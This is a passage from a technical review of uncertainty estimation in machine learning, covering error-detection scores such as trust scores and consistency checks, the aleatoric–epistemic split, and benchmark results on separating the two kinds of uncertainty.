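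On clean images, the consistency score was worse than top-class probability at finding errors in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, where only a final layer learned the new task, its AUROC was .819, compared with .876 for top-class probability (a difference of .057, 95% confidence interval .043 to .073). For networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, the difference was .016. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

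The reason is that a label changes only when another class's logit, the raw output the model converts into a probability, overtakes the highest one. Suppose the two highest logits are 4.0 and 1.0 for one image and 4.0 and 3.5 for another, and that blurring lowers the highest by 0.4 and raises the runner-up by 0.4. The first image keeps its label, by 3.6 to 1.4, but the second changes, because 3.9 now exceeds 3.6. The second image's gap was already narrow before the blur, and its top-class probability reflected that.

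Consistency would add information beyond the gap if wrong predictions moved further than right ones with the same gap. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps and found that the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of .515, which is close to chance.

The check was more useful when noise had made the network overconfident. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10, a score based on blurring alone had an AUROC of .878, against .753 for the gap between the two highest logits. Blurring removes some of the noise, so it can expose predictions that depended on it. Adding the consistency measures to ordinary confidence raised the AUROC by .13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled images with the same corruption, but by only .002 when they fitted it on other kinds of corruption. This makes the advantage hard to use in practice, because a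 hospital is unlikely to have labelled examples of a scanner fault before it occurs.

Consistency also helped detect adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that the network misclassifies them. It separated them from clean images with an AUROC of .83, against .37 for top-class probability. An attacker who knew about the check could push its AUROC below .10, but then fewer than a tenth of the attacks still changed the predicted label.

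Averaging the probabilities over shifted and mirrored copies of an image found errors better than measuring their disagreement. On the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, this average had an AUROC of .939, against .920 for ordinary top-class probability, but in a separate group of 13 models both had an AUROC of .865.

Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues in which no single score was consistently best for medical images under distribution shift. The result does not support replacing top-class probability with one other score in every case, but top-class probability was not always the best choice either.

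### Where distance helps

Distance tends to help when nearby training examples are a good guide to the right answer and the model has failed to learn from them. Suppose a model makes 15 errors. If the nearest example has the right class for 12 of them, at least 12 errors have trust scores below 1, because the predicted class is not the nearest. If instead the nearest example has the same wrong class as the prediction for 13 of them, those 13 score above 1, and the trust score can flag them only if they score lower than most correct predictions.

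*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* compares the trust score with top-class probability for three types of classifier. Its own combined method turns the distances to several nearby examples of each class into similarities, then feeds these and the class probabilities into a small network. The AUROCs on three tables of measurements were:

| Dataset | Classifier | Top-class probability | Trust score | Combined method |
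|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letters | Logistic regression | .85 | .96 | .99 |
| Printed letters | Random forest | .94 | .91 | .96 |
| Printed letters | Neural network | .91 | .89 | .95 |
| Satellite images | Logistic regression | .88 | .92 | .93 |
| Satellite images | Random forest | .90 | .89 | .91 |
| Satellite images | Neural network | .84 | .88 | .92 |
| Credit card default | Logistic regression | .65 | .62 | .68 |
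| Credit card default | Random forest | .69 | .60 | .69 |
| Credit card default | Neural network | .69 | .60 | .70 |

The trust score improved most on the model's own probability for printed letters classified with logistic regression. Logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries between classes, so it gets some letters wrong that could be identified correctly from their neighbours. On the same letters, the random forest's own probabilities found errors better than the trust score did. For credit card default, the trust score did worse than the model's own probability with every classifier, probably because customers with similar records often have different outcomes. The kidney cells and chest X-rays had a similar overlap between classes.

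The combined method did better than either source alone in all nine cases, though on credit card default with a random forest the lead over top-class probability was less than .01. It also had the advantage of learning from extra labelled cases, which neither the plain trust score nor the probability uses.

The trust score also did better than top-class probability on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, .87 to .84, although Jiang and colleagues had found little or no benefit on that dataset. But the baseline of .84 was low, since Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional network reached .94 on CIFAR-10 with top-class probability alone.

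*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that predict how gene activity in a cell changes when one gene is suppressed. These models give no class probabilities. The paper's trust score is the distance from the predicted change to the most similar change in the training data, so it compares outputs rather than inputs. Smaller distances went with more accurate predictions, with an average rank correlation of .81 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect match. Replacing the predicted change with the true one, which is unknown before the experiment, raised the correlation only to .88. Among predictions of similar size, the score also ranked accuracy better than the three alternatives, which included the distance to the ten nearest changes.

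Distance works well here because the models predict accurately when a response resembles one from training, and poorly otherwise. The average correlation between predicted and measured changes was .34 to .44 across all test cases, depending on the model, but .07 to .14 for responses far from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues removed whole families of related genes from training, distance became a weaker guide to errors. The expected relationship held in nine of twelve tests and reversed in the other three, though those reversals could have been due to chance.

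The latest evidence for image classifiers is mixed. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) propose a score for how typical an image's features are of its class, including differences that hardly affect top-class probability. They report that it matched or improved the AUROC in 379 of 385 tests under distribution shift, with larger gains where top-class probability was weaker. This is the strongest recent result in favour of such scores, but it comes from the method's developers.

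*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a less favourable result on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With 250 labelled images for setting the cut-off, its distance-based methods could not certify an error rate of 5%. The experiment used a simple distance and one network, trained once, and did not test distribution shift, so it does not contradict Shin and Kim. Distance may mostly repeat information already in a well-trained network's confidence, which would explain the result, but *ShiftGuard* does not test this.

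### Choosing a score

The evidence supports using top-class probability by default, and replacing it only if another score finds errors better on labelled cases like those the model will be used on. Detecting a small difference between scores requires a large test set. If a model is wrong on 5% of 1,000 cases, there are only 50 errors to rank, too few to tell whether a difference of .01 in AUROC is real.

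A trust score is most worth trying with a simple classifier, or with one that gives no usable probability. Before computing it, one can check how often the nearest training example has the right class, especially in cases the model gets wrong. The trust score is unlikely to help if this rarely happens. If it happens often, combining distance with top-class probability will probably work better than distance alone, provided there are enough labelled cases to fit the combination and separate ones to test it.

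If extra computing time is available, averaging predictions from several networks or several views of an image is also worth testing. Consistency checks make sense mainly when the kind of noise is known and labelled examples of it are available.

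## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty: definitions and measures

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. A low confidence score does not show what would make the prediction less uncertain.

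Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may find both answers equally likely in each case. They can learn from a dictionary that *kichwa* means head, but they can't look up how the coin will land.

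Both kinds of uncertainty can occur when a model outlines tumours on medical scans. Suppose one scan shows a tumour with a blurry edge, and three radiologists draw the edge in three different places. Training on thousands more scans of this quality would teach the model that such edges are ambiguous, but not where this one lies, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Another scan is sharp and the radiologists agree about it, but it comes from a type of machine that was absent from the training data. The model may outline the tumour badly, and training on labelled scans from that machine would help, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

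### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from *alea*, Latin for dice, and "epistemic" from *episteme*, Greek for knowledge. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both ideas in the work of Blaise Pascal in the seventeenth century. With Pierre de Fermat, he studied how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, whose outcome can differ each time it is played. His wager about the existence of God concerned a single fact that is either true or false, so uncertainty about it comes from a lack of knowledge.

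The terms later spread to risk analysis and from there to machine learning, as Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. They became popular among machine-learning researchers largely through papers by Yarin Gal and his co-authors. One of these, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), applied the distinction to networks that label each pixel in an image or estimate each pixel's distance from the camera.

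### What counts as reducible

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if not. The label therefore depends on what the modeller can change. Gruber and colleagues point out that someone who could measure a die's starting position and every rotation could predict the result of the roll, even though a die roll is the standard example of pure chance.

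Suppose a model predicts an infection from age and symptoms, and half of the patients with a certain combination are infected. With only these inputs, more training data cannot raise the model's accuracy above 50% for these patients. A blood test might split them into two equal groups with infection rates of 95% and 5%, which would raise the best possible accuracy to 95% and remove most of the aleatoric uncertainty. The test can also add epistemic uncertainty, because the model has to learn what the results mean, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that fitting a model with more inputs takes more data.

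### Entropy and its decomposition

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. For two classes, it ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has .5. For four classes, the maximum is 2 bits. The tissue patch with the confident prediction from the Google PAIR essay, [.01, .02, .01, .96], has an entropy of 0.30 bits. The patch with the doubtful prediction, [.01, .02, .36, .61], has an entropy of 1.14 bits.

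A single prediction has only one entropy, but an ensemble allows a decomposition. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, give the standard version:

- total uncertainty = the entropy of the members' averaged prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of the members' own entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

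These are the results, in bits, for three ensembles of two networks each:

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [.5, .5] | [.5, .5] | [.5, .5] | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [.5, .5] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [.9, .1] | [.5, .5] | [.7, .3] | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

In the bottom row, the networks' predictions have entropies of 0.47 and 1, which average 0.73. The averaged prediction [.7, .3] has an entropy of 0.88. The difference of 0.15 is the epistemic part. This difference is never negative, because the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies.

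The ensembles in the top two rows have the same averaged prediction and the same total uncertainty, so a screen that displays only the total shows 1 bit for both. In one ensemble, both networks output [.5, .5], rating the case as ambiguous. In the other, the networks output [1, 0] and [0, 1]. These predictions are each certain but contradict each other, which suggests that the training data did not settle how to classify such a case.

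In the three-network example from the first section, the networks gave pattern 5 probabilities of .62, .60 and .61 on one patch and .90, .55 and .38 on another. If each patch is classified only as pattern 5 or not, the total uncertainty is 0.96 bits for both. The epistemic part is almost zero for the first patch, where the networks agree, and 0.16 bits for the second.

The split can be less intuitive than these examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average probability of heads is ½ for both, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the fair coin, all of it is aleatoric. For the unknown coin, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 of epistemic, although nobody knows anything about that coin. If we learned that it lands on heads 99% of the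 time, only 0.08 bits would remain. The aleatoric part is thus an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) warns that this estimate can be highly inaccurate.

### The same split with variances

Variance can replace entropy in the decomposition. For a class with probability *p*, the variance of the outcome (1 if the case belongs to the class, 0 if not) is *p*(1 − *p*). Total uncertainty is this variance computed from the members' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the variances computed from each member's prediction, and the epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities. All three are summed over the classes. Two networks that predict [.9, .1] and [.5, .5] have a total uncertainty of .42, of which .34 is aleatoric and .08 epistemic. In tests on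 wines, insects and hospital patients, Hoarau and colleagues found little difference between the entropy and variance versions.

Variance is more useful when the model predicts a quantity, such as the distance from the camera to a wall. Kendall and Gal trained networks to output two numbers for each pixel: the predicted distance *ŷ* and a noise variance σ². Nobody has to label the images with the right amount of noise, because the network learns it from the loss function. For a pixel whose true distance is *y*, the loss is

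(*y* − *ŷ*)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where the logarithm is the natural one. Dividing by σ² makes an error cost less when the predicted noise is high. The second term makes high noise costly in itself, so that the network can't escape every penalty by predicting huge noise everywhere. With an error of 4 metres on one pixel and 0.5 metres on another, the losses are:

| Predicted noise variance | Loss for an error of 4 m | Loss for an error of 0.5 m |
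|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.89 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.30 |

The loss for a given error is lowest when the predicted noise variance equals the squared error, which is 16 square metres for an error of 4 metres. But the network must predict the variance from the image alone, so it learns the typical squared error for each kind of pixel, such as those on a featureless wall.

This loss also lets the network discount noisy points. During training, a point pulls the predicted distance towards its true value with a strength equal to the error divided by σ². An error of 4 metres pulls with a strength of 4 if the noise variance is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 16. A region where the measured distances are often wrong therefore has less influence on what the network learns. Kendall and Gal report that this reduced the average relative error on one set of images from .167 to .149. (For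 their experiments they used a version of the loss based on absolute errors, which usually works better for images.)

The predicted noise covers only the aleatoric part. For the epistemic part, Kendall and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image. The total is the sum of two terms:

total variance = variance of the predicted distances + average of the predicted noise variances

If two runs of a model predict 10 and 12 metres, with noise variances of 3 and 5, the predictions have a variance of 1 around their mean of 11. The average noise variance is 4, so the total variance is 5, and a fifth of it comes from the difference between the runs. Estimating the noise adds almost nothing to the computing time, but 50 dropout runs can make a prediction 50 times slower.

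### What Kendall and Gal found

If the two measures behave as their names suggest, more training data should lower the epistemic part and leave the aleatoric part unchanged, and unfamiliar images should raise only the epistemic part. Kendall and Gal checked this by training networks on a quarter, half or all of the training images in Make3D, a set of outdoor images with measured distances. They then tested the networks on other Make3D images and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes.

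| Training data | Test images | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.51 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.52 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.49 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.39 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.46 | 4.87 |

The results fit the prediction well. Each doubling of the training data cut the epistemic variance by around 40%, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed. Indoor scenes raised only the epistemic variance.

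In a second experiment, networks assigned a class to each pixel of a street scene. When Kendall and Gal tested the fully trained network on indoor scenes instead, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, as expected, but the aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. This is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar images.

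Kendall and Gal's maps for individual images are easier to interpret. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and at large distances. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on objects that were rare in the training images, such as people. Yet when Kendall and Gal built models with only one of the two measures, the rankings of pixels by reliability were similar. They suggest that each measure, when used alone, partly makes up for the absence of the other.

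### Distance and density

Some methods estimate the two kinds of uncertainty without an ensemble, from a case's position among the training examples. They treat disagreement among the case's neighbours as aleatoric uncertainty and a large distance from all of them as epistemic. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes aleatoric uncertainty as high where training examples are dense but their classes mix, and epistemic uncertainty as high where examples are sparse.

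One version, which Hoarau and colleagues also tested, treats each neighbour as a vote. A neighbour at distance *d* gives its own class a weight of 0.8 × exp(−γ*d*²), where γ sets how fast the weight shrinks with distance. The rest of the vote is undecided. Suppose two neighbours, one from class A and one from class B, are so close that each gives its class the full 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided. Multiplying the votes gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for undecided. In the remaining 0.64, the votes contradict each other, so the method discards it and rescales the rest to add up to 1. This gives 0.44 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.11 for undecided.

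With two classes, the undecided share is the epistemic uncertainty. To get the aleatoric uncertainty, the method splits the undecided share evenly between the classes, giving each a probability of .5 here. It then multiplies each class's decided share by −log₂ of that class's probability and adds the results. Here the sum is .44 × 1 + .44 × 1, which comes to .89 when the shares aren't rounded first. The table compares this case with others, where "far" means a neighbour's weight has dropped from .8 to .04.

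| Two nearest neighbours | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| One A and one B, both close | .89 | .11 |
| One A and one B, both far | .08 | .92 |
| Both A, both close | .03 | .04 |
| Both A, both far | .07 | .92 |

The trust score does not distinguish between the cases in the top two rows. Its ratio is 1 in both because A and B are equally far away, whereas the two measures in the table almost swap values from one row to the other.

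Other methods measure the distance to the centre of each class, which avoids searching through all the training examples. DUQ, one of the nine scores that Bernhardt and colleagues compared, works this way. A case far from every centre has high epistemic uncertainty, and a case about equally far from several centres has high aleatoric uncertainty. Hoarau and colleagues found that this approach did about as well as the others on the simplest dataset but very badly on the more complex ones. They attribute the poor results to the classifier that the method requires, not to the way it divides the uncertainty.

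### What each kind tells a user to do

When aleatoric uncertainty is high, another measurement of the same case, such as a sharper scan or a biopsy, may help. If none is available, the user has to accept the ambiguity and plan for more than one possible answer. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the developers can collect and label similar cases and retrain the model. Collecting data and retraining take too long for a patient who is waiting for a diagnosis, so that case should go to a human expert.

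The distinction also helps developers decide which cases to label. Gruber and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which labelling the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random cases or those with the highest entropy. Adding cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

Hoarau and colleagues turned these responses into a procedure. The model first produces a prediction set, a list of classes meant to contain the true one at a stated rate. If the list has only one class, the system accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it adds labelled examples to the training data if the epistemic uncertainty is at least as large as the aleatoric uncertainty, and requests a new type of measurement if the aleatoric uncertainty is larger. For one beetle, a photograph and the place of collection were enough for the system to accept a prediction,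 while another also required a DNA sequence.

The choice of measurement mattered in their hospital data. From basic records such as age, weight and blood pressure, the model detected none of the *E. coli* infections. Adding standard laboratory tests raised the share detected to 2%, and adding microbiological cultures raised it to 40%. For hypertension, the share rose from 21% to 30% with the laboratory tests, then fell to 27% with the cultures. High aleatoric uncertainty can therefore justify a further test, but it doesn't show which test would be worth its cost.

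The procedure also depends on the two numbers being directly comparable, which Hoarau and colleagues call a reasonable default. The unknown coin is a counterexample. Its aleatoric part of 0.72 bits exceeds its epistemic part of 0.28, so the rule would call for a new type of measurement, even though the obvious next step is to flip the coin a few more times.

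## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Labelling a prediction's uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic is useful only if the two numbers behind the labels measure different things. With most current methods for classifying images, the two numbers rise and fall together. Researchers also disagree about what each number should measure. Newer methods can produce two clearly different numbers, but those numbers aren't necessarily correct.

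### One name for several quantities

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that researchers use "aleatoric" for several quantities that can differ. Suppose the pathologists who labelled the training images split 80/20 between patterns 3 and 4 on a certain kind of tissue patch, while the specialists who labelled the test images split 95/5. The network is too simple to distinguish these patches from a more ambiguous kind, so even with unlimited training data it would predict 60/40. Two such networks, trained on a small sample and combined in an ensemble, predict 95/5 and 90/10.

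| Quantity | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the training labels | [.8, .2] | 0.72 bits |
| Spread of the test labels | [.95, .05] | 0.29 bits |
| What would remain after unlimited data | [.6, .4] | 0.97 bits |
| Current estimate from the usual formula | [.95, .05] and [.9, .1] | 0.38 bits on average |

Any of these could appear on a screen as the aleatoric uncertainty. A more flexible network would end at 80/20, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.72 comes from the network's limits. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper about uncertainty in language models, that researchers classify this difference in opposite ways. Some call it aleatoric because more data would not remove it from this network, while others call it epistemic because a better network would remove it.

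The uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data also depends on which data people collect. A million more scans from one hospital may not reduce a model's uncertainty about scans from another hospital's scanner.

The choice between entropy and variance as a measure of uncertainty depends on how the prediction will be used. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available decision, calculated from the model's predictive distribution. If the task is to predict a single number and the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean of that distribution, and the expected loss is its variance. If the task is to give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the best prediction is the distribution itself, and the expected loss is its entropy.

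Variance and entropy can rank cases in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives one tumour a 99% probability of being 10 mm wide and a 1% probability of being 60 mm. It considers a second tumour equally likely to be 10 or 12 mm wide. The variance is 24.75 mm² for the first tumour and 1 mm² for the second, but the entropy is 0.08 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. A doctor worried about missing a very large tumour would want to see the variance.

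*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also tests how well the formula's epistemic part estimates the drop in entropy that unlimited data would bring. It uses models simple enough that the true drop can be calculated. The estimate was often far off when the models were trained on few examples, and improved with more. In some earlier experiments with larger models, assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear might have been more accurate than using the estimate.

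Using this estimate to choose which cases to label still worked better than using total entropy, probably because the estimate better predicts how much the next label will change the model.

### Disagreement and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy formula but conclude that it measures conflict between the possible answers, not ignorance. In the previous section, a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 had only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, gets 1 bit, the maximum, although we know far more about it because we have ruled out every chance of heads except 0 and 1.

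They also object that the result depends on where the plausible values lie, not only on how widely they spread. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from .3 to .7, the formula gives 0.04 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If it could be anything from .6 to 1, an equally wide range, the formula gives 0.07 bits.

The formula is defensible. Finding out which of the two trick coins we have would tell us the result of every later flip, whereas finding out the exact bias of the unknown coin would still leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average. The epistemic part is therefore right as a measure of how much learning the truth would help to predict the outcome, but misleading if users take it as a measure of how little the model knows. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the trick coin has maximal epistemic uncertainty under one common definition and almost none under another.

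Wimmer and colleagues tested two methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. One was an ensemble of ten networks, and the other was the Laplace approximation, which draws slightly different versions of one network. Giving a model more data of the same kind should not lower its aleatoric uncertainty, but the estimate fell in three of the four combinations of dataset and method. In Kendall and Gal's experiments on predicting distances to the camera, the aleatoric estimate had hardly changed. When Wimmer and colleagues shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate stayed very low in all but one combination.

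The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also depended on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. With the Laplace method, almost only the epistemic estimate rose, as one would hope for an unfamiliar shape, but with the ensemble the aleatoric estimate rose too.

### Two estimates that rise together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of these produce a range of predictions for each image, as an ensemble does, so the formula can split their uncertainty in two. The rank correlation between the two parts is 1 if they put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between .78 and .99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least .93 for eleven of them on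 CIFAR-10.

Kirchhof and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the benchmark, report that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, which is the epistemic estimates' task. They were also about equally good at the aleatoric estimates' task, predicting which images human annotators would disagree about.

Part of the correlation comes from the data. Ambiguous images are underrepresented in ImageNet, so a network learns less about them and should have more of both kinds of uncertainty. To measure this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimate with the actual disagreement among annotators. That disagreement had a correlation of at most .45 with the models' epistemic estimates, so the data alone cannot explain correlations of .78 and above.

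Another reason is that both estimates come from the same probabilities. Suppose two networks choose between two classes. On one image, the gap between the two classes' logits is 4 for one network and 6 for the other. On a second image, the gaps are −1 and 1. The networks' gaps differ by 2 on both images, but softmax turns large gaps into probabilities close to 1, so the networks' probabilities differ much less on the first image.

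| Gaps between the logits | Probabilities of the first class | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | .982 and .998 | 0.08 bits | 0.005 bits |
| −1 and 1 | .27 and .73 | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |

Both estimates are much higher for the second image. The formula allows one to be high without the other. If two networks predict [1, 0] and [0, 1], for example, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. But the high correlations suggest that trained networks rarely disagree so confidently. Epistemic uncertainty also distorts the aleatoric estimate directly, because a model that has learned little about a type of case can't reliably estimate how ambiguous it is.

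Taking the two estimates from different sources helps separate them. When Mucsányi and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance for the epistemic estimate and an ordinary network's output for the aleatoric one, the correlation between the two fell to .15. The distance also detected corrupted images better than any other method. However, the researchers had trained it on images with the same level of corruption as the test images, and its lead vanished at the next level of corruption. For aleatoric uncertainty, almost every method's estimates had a correlation of only .37 to .46 with annotator disagreement.

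### Comparing the estimates with known true values

A low correlation shows that two estimates differ, but not that either is accurate. Testing accuracy requires the true amounts of uncertainty, which are unknown for real data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, therefore kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new outcomes for them. Each outcome was the value of a randomly drawn function plus noise of a known size. Because they knew how the outcomes were generated, they could work out which functions were still plausible given a model's training data.

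The true aleatoric uncertainty of a case is the variance of the noise. The true epistemic uncertainty is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the values of the functions that are still plausible. Suppose 9 and 11 are equally plausible values and the model predicts 13. The epistemic uncertainty is (4² + 2²)/2 = 10. This is the variance of the plausible values around their mean of 10, which is 1, plus the squared distance from that mean to the prediction, which is 9. If all the members of an ensemble predicted 13, there would be no disagreement between them, so their epistemic estimate would be 0.

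Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, which differed in the type of function, the noise and how well the training data covered the inputs. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from .42 to .86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from .16 to .69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two best methods both used Gaussian processes, models whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training examples. Every method tracked the spread of the plausible values better than it tracked the full epistemic uncertainty, so the methods tended to miss the part that comes from the model's error.

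In this framework, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the plausible values had an average correlation of .42, so some correlation between the estimates is to be expected. The two estimates from an ensemble of networks had a correlation of .36, while those from one tree-based method reached 1.00. Wizgall and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2024 benchmark, conclude that the problem is less severe than that benchmark suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty means only the spread. When it also included the model's own error, the estimates were generally more strongly correlated than the true values.

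The methods with the least excess correlation were not the most accurate, so a low correlation is poor evidence that a split is right. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, a common test of epistemic estimates, can also mislead. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and ranked the models by how well their epistemic estimates detected red wines. This ranking closely matched the ranking by accuracy. But when they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the two rankings had little in common.

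These results are for predicted quantities and depend on how the outcomes were generated, although the best and worst methods were the same for all three types of function. The framework has not yet been applied to images or classification.

### Training the two estimates on different targets

A model may predict [.5, .5] both for a question with two valid answers and for a question with one right answer that it hasn't learned. The prediction alone cannot show which case applies. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues cite a proof of this by Tomov and colleagues, and respond by giving the model extra information during training (*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, 2026).

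Their system classifies text such as restaurant reviews. It first predicts simpler properties, such as whether the review praises the service, and then uses these to predict the overall label. One output learns to predict the size of the model's errors on these properties, and this is the epistemic estimate. Another learns to predict how much the human annotators disagreed, and this is the aleatoric estimate. If three of five annotators call the service positive and two choose "unknown", the target for the aleatoric output is the entropy of [.6, .4], or 0.97 bits. The two outputs share no trainable parameters, so training one does not change the other. A penalty also discourages them from correlating.

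Across five text datasets, the correlation between the two estimates was .05 to .08, against .75 to .84 for standard methods. The table gives the rank correlations for two of the datasets:

| Dataset | Correlation | Ensemble | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Between the two estimates | .79 | .05 |
| Restaurant reviews | Epistemic estimate with errors | .28 | .35 |
| Restaurant reviews | Aleatoric estimate with ambiguity | .41 | .74 |
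| Questions with several answers | Between the two estimates | .78 | .07 |
| Questions with several answers | Epistemic estimate with errors | .31 | .38 |
| Questions with several answers | Aleatoric estimate with ambiguity | .25 | .45 |

Without the penalty, the correlation between the estimates ranged from .12 to .23 in 24 runs on the restaurant reviews, all with the same random seed. The separate outputs therefore seem to account for most of the reduction.

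The clearest gain is in the aleatoric estimate, partly because that output was trained on annotator disagreement and the ensemble was not. This advantage is fair if the aim is to predict disagreement, but it requires several labels for each training example, and many datasets have only one.

The epistemic estimate is harder to interpret, because prediction errors cannot always be reduced. If half of all annotators would call a review positive, a perfect model would predict .5 and still have an error of .5, whichever label counts as correct. Under this target, that error would count as epistemic uncertainty, although more data could not reduce it. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the estimate does respond to data, because a training gradient for the epistemic output shrank from 0.687 to 0.646 when they used all the training data instead of a quarter. This is weak evidence, because a smaller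 gradient does not show that the estimated uncertainty fell.

They also used the two estimates to sort questions into four groups, with suggested actions such as collecting more data or asking a human to review the answer. The groups were about equal in size, whereas a standard method put 79% of the questions into the two groups where both estimates were high or both were low. But sorting the questions by two random numbers would also produce equal groups. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 83% across the groups, but they did not test whether the suggested actions improved the results.

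*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that keeps disagreement as the epistemic estimate and trains only the aleatoric estimate on annotators' labels. The paper reports that on restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of .74 with annotator disagreement, compared with .35 for an ensemble. On a dataset with 28 emotions, the correlations were only .18 and .11, so training on annotators' labels does not guarantee a good estimate.

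### When the system can ask a question

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the two categories are a poor fit for language-model agents, such as chatbots that can search for information and ask questions. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol to give but doesn't mention the patient's age or weight. More than one answer could be right, and more training would not reveal which patient the user means. The uncertainty therefore looks aleatoric, but the agent can remove much of it by asking.

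Uncertainty that seems epistemic can also turn out to be impossible to reduce. For example, an agent that is uncertain about the date of a historical event may search for it and find only sources that contradict each other. A label given at the start of a conversation can therefore be wrong a few messages later.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose studying three things instead:

- uncertainty about what the user means or wants the agent to do
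- follow-up questions that reduce this uncertainty
- explanations in words of why the agent is uncertain, which answers are possible and what information would help

They present these as research directions rather than tested methods, and expect them to make conversations more transparent. A useful test would compare the errors that follow-up questions prevent with the time users spend on them. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that separate aleatoric and epistemic numbers have been useful for more structured tasks such as classification.

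### What a display can claim

An uncertainty label is safest when it describes what the system measured. A claim that more data would help is a prediction, so it needs its own evidence.

| What the system measures | Reasonable label | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
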